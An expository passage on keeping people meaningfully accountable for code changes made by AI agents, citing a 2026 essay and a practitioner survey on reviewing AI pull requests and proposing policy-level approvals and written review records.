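An approval is meaningful only if the approver can refuse without being punished for the delay, and has enough time and knowledge of the business to see what could go wrong. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), which applies philosophical work on AI agents to software teams, warns that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. It suggests keeping agents' changes small enough for one person to read and listing every choice the task did not specify. In the shop, the list might include "refunds the full list price when a customer returns one discounted item", which a finance manager could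 reject in seconds. Nobody has tested these suggestions with software teams.

Reviewers seem to want someone to take responsibility for code before they approve it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they judge pull requests from people and from AI. They reported placing more value on clear statements of ownership and on knowing where the code came from when AI wrote the changes, and being more likely to withhold approval if doubts remained. These are self-reports, and reviewers may be less strict in practice, especially when they are busy.

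People can also be accountable for a rule instead of for each change. A manager could approve a policy that lets styling changes merge without review, set the revert rate at which the policy ends, and answer for the changes it lets through. Unlike an engineer who approves 60 changes a day, that manager would have data, time to think and the power to withdraw the policy.

For a riskier change, the approver could record what they checked, what they left to others and which risk they accepted. An engineer at an online shop might write, "I tested refunds on discounted orders against last month's accounts and relied on CI tests for the rest." If the tax calculation turns out to be wrong, the shop will know that no person had checked it and can assign someone to check it next time.
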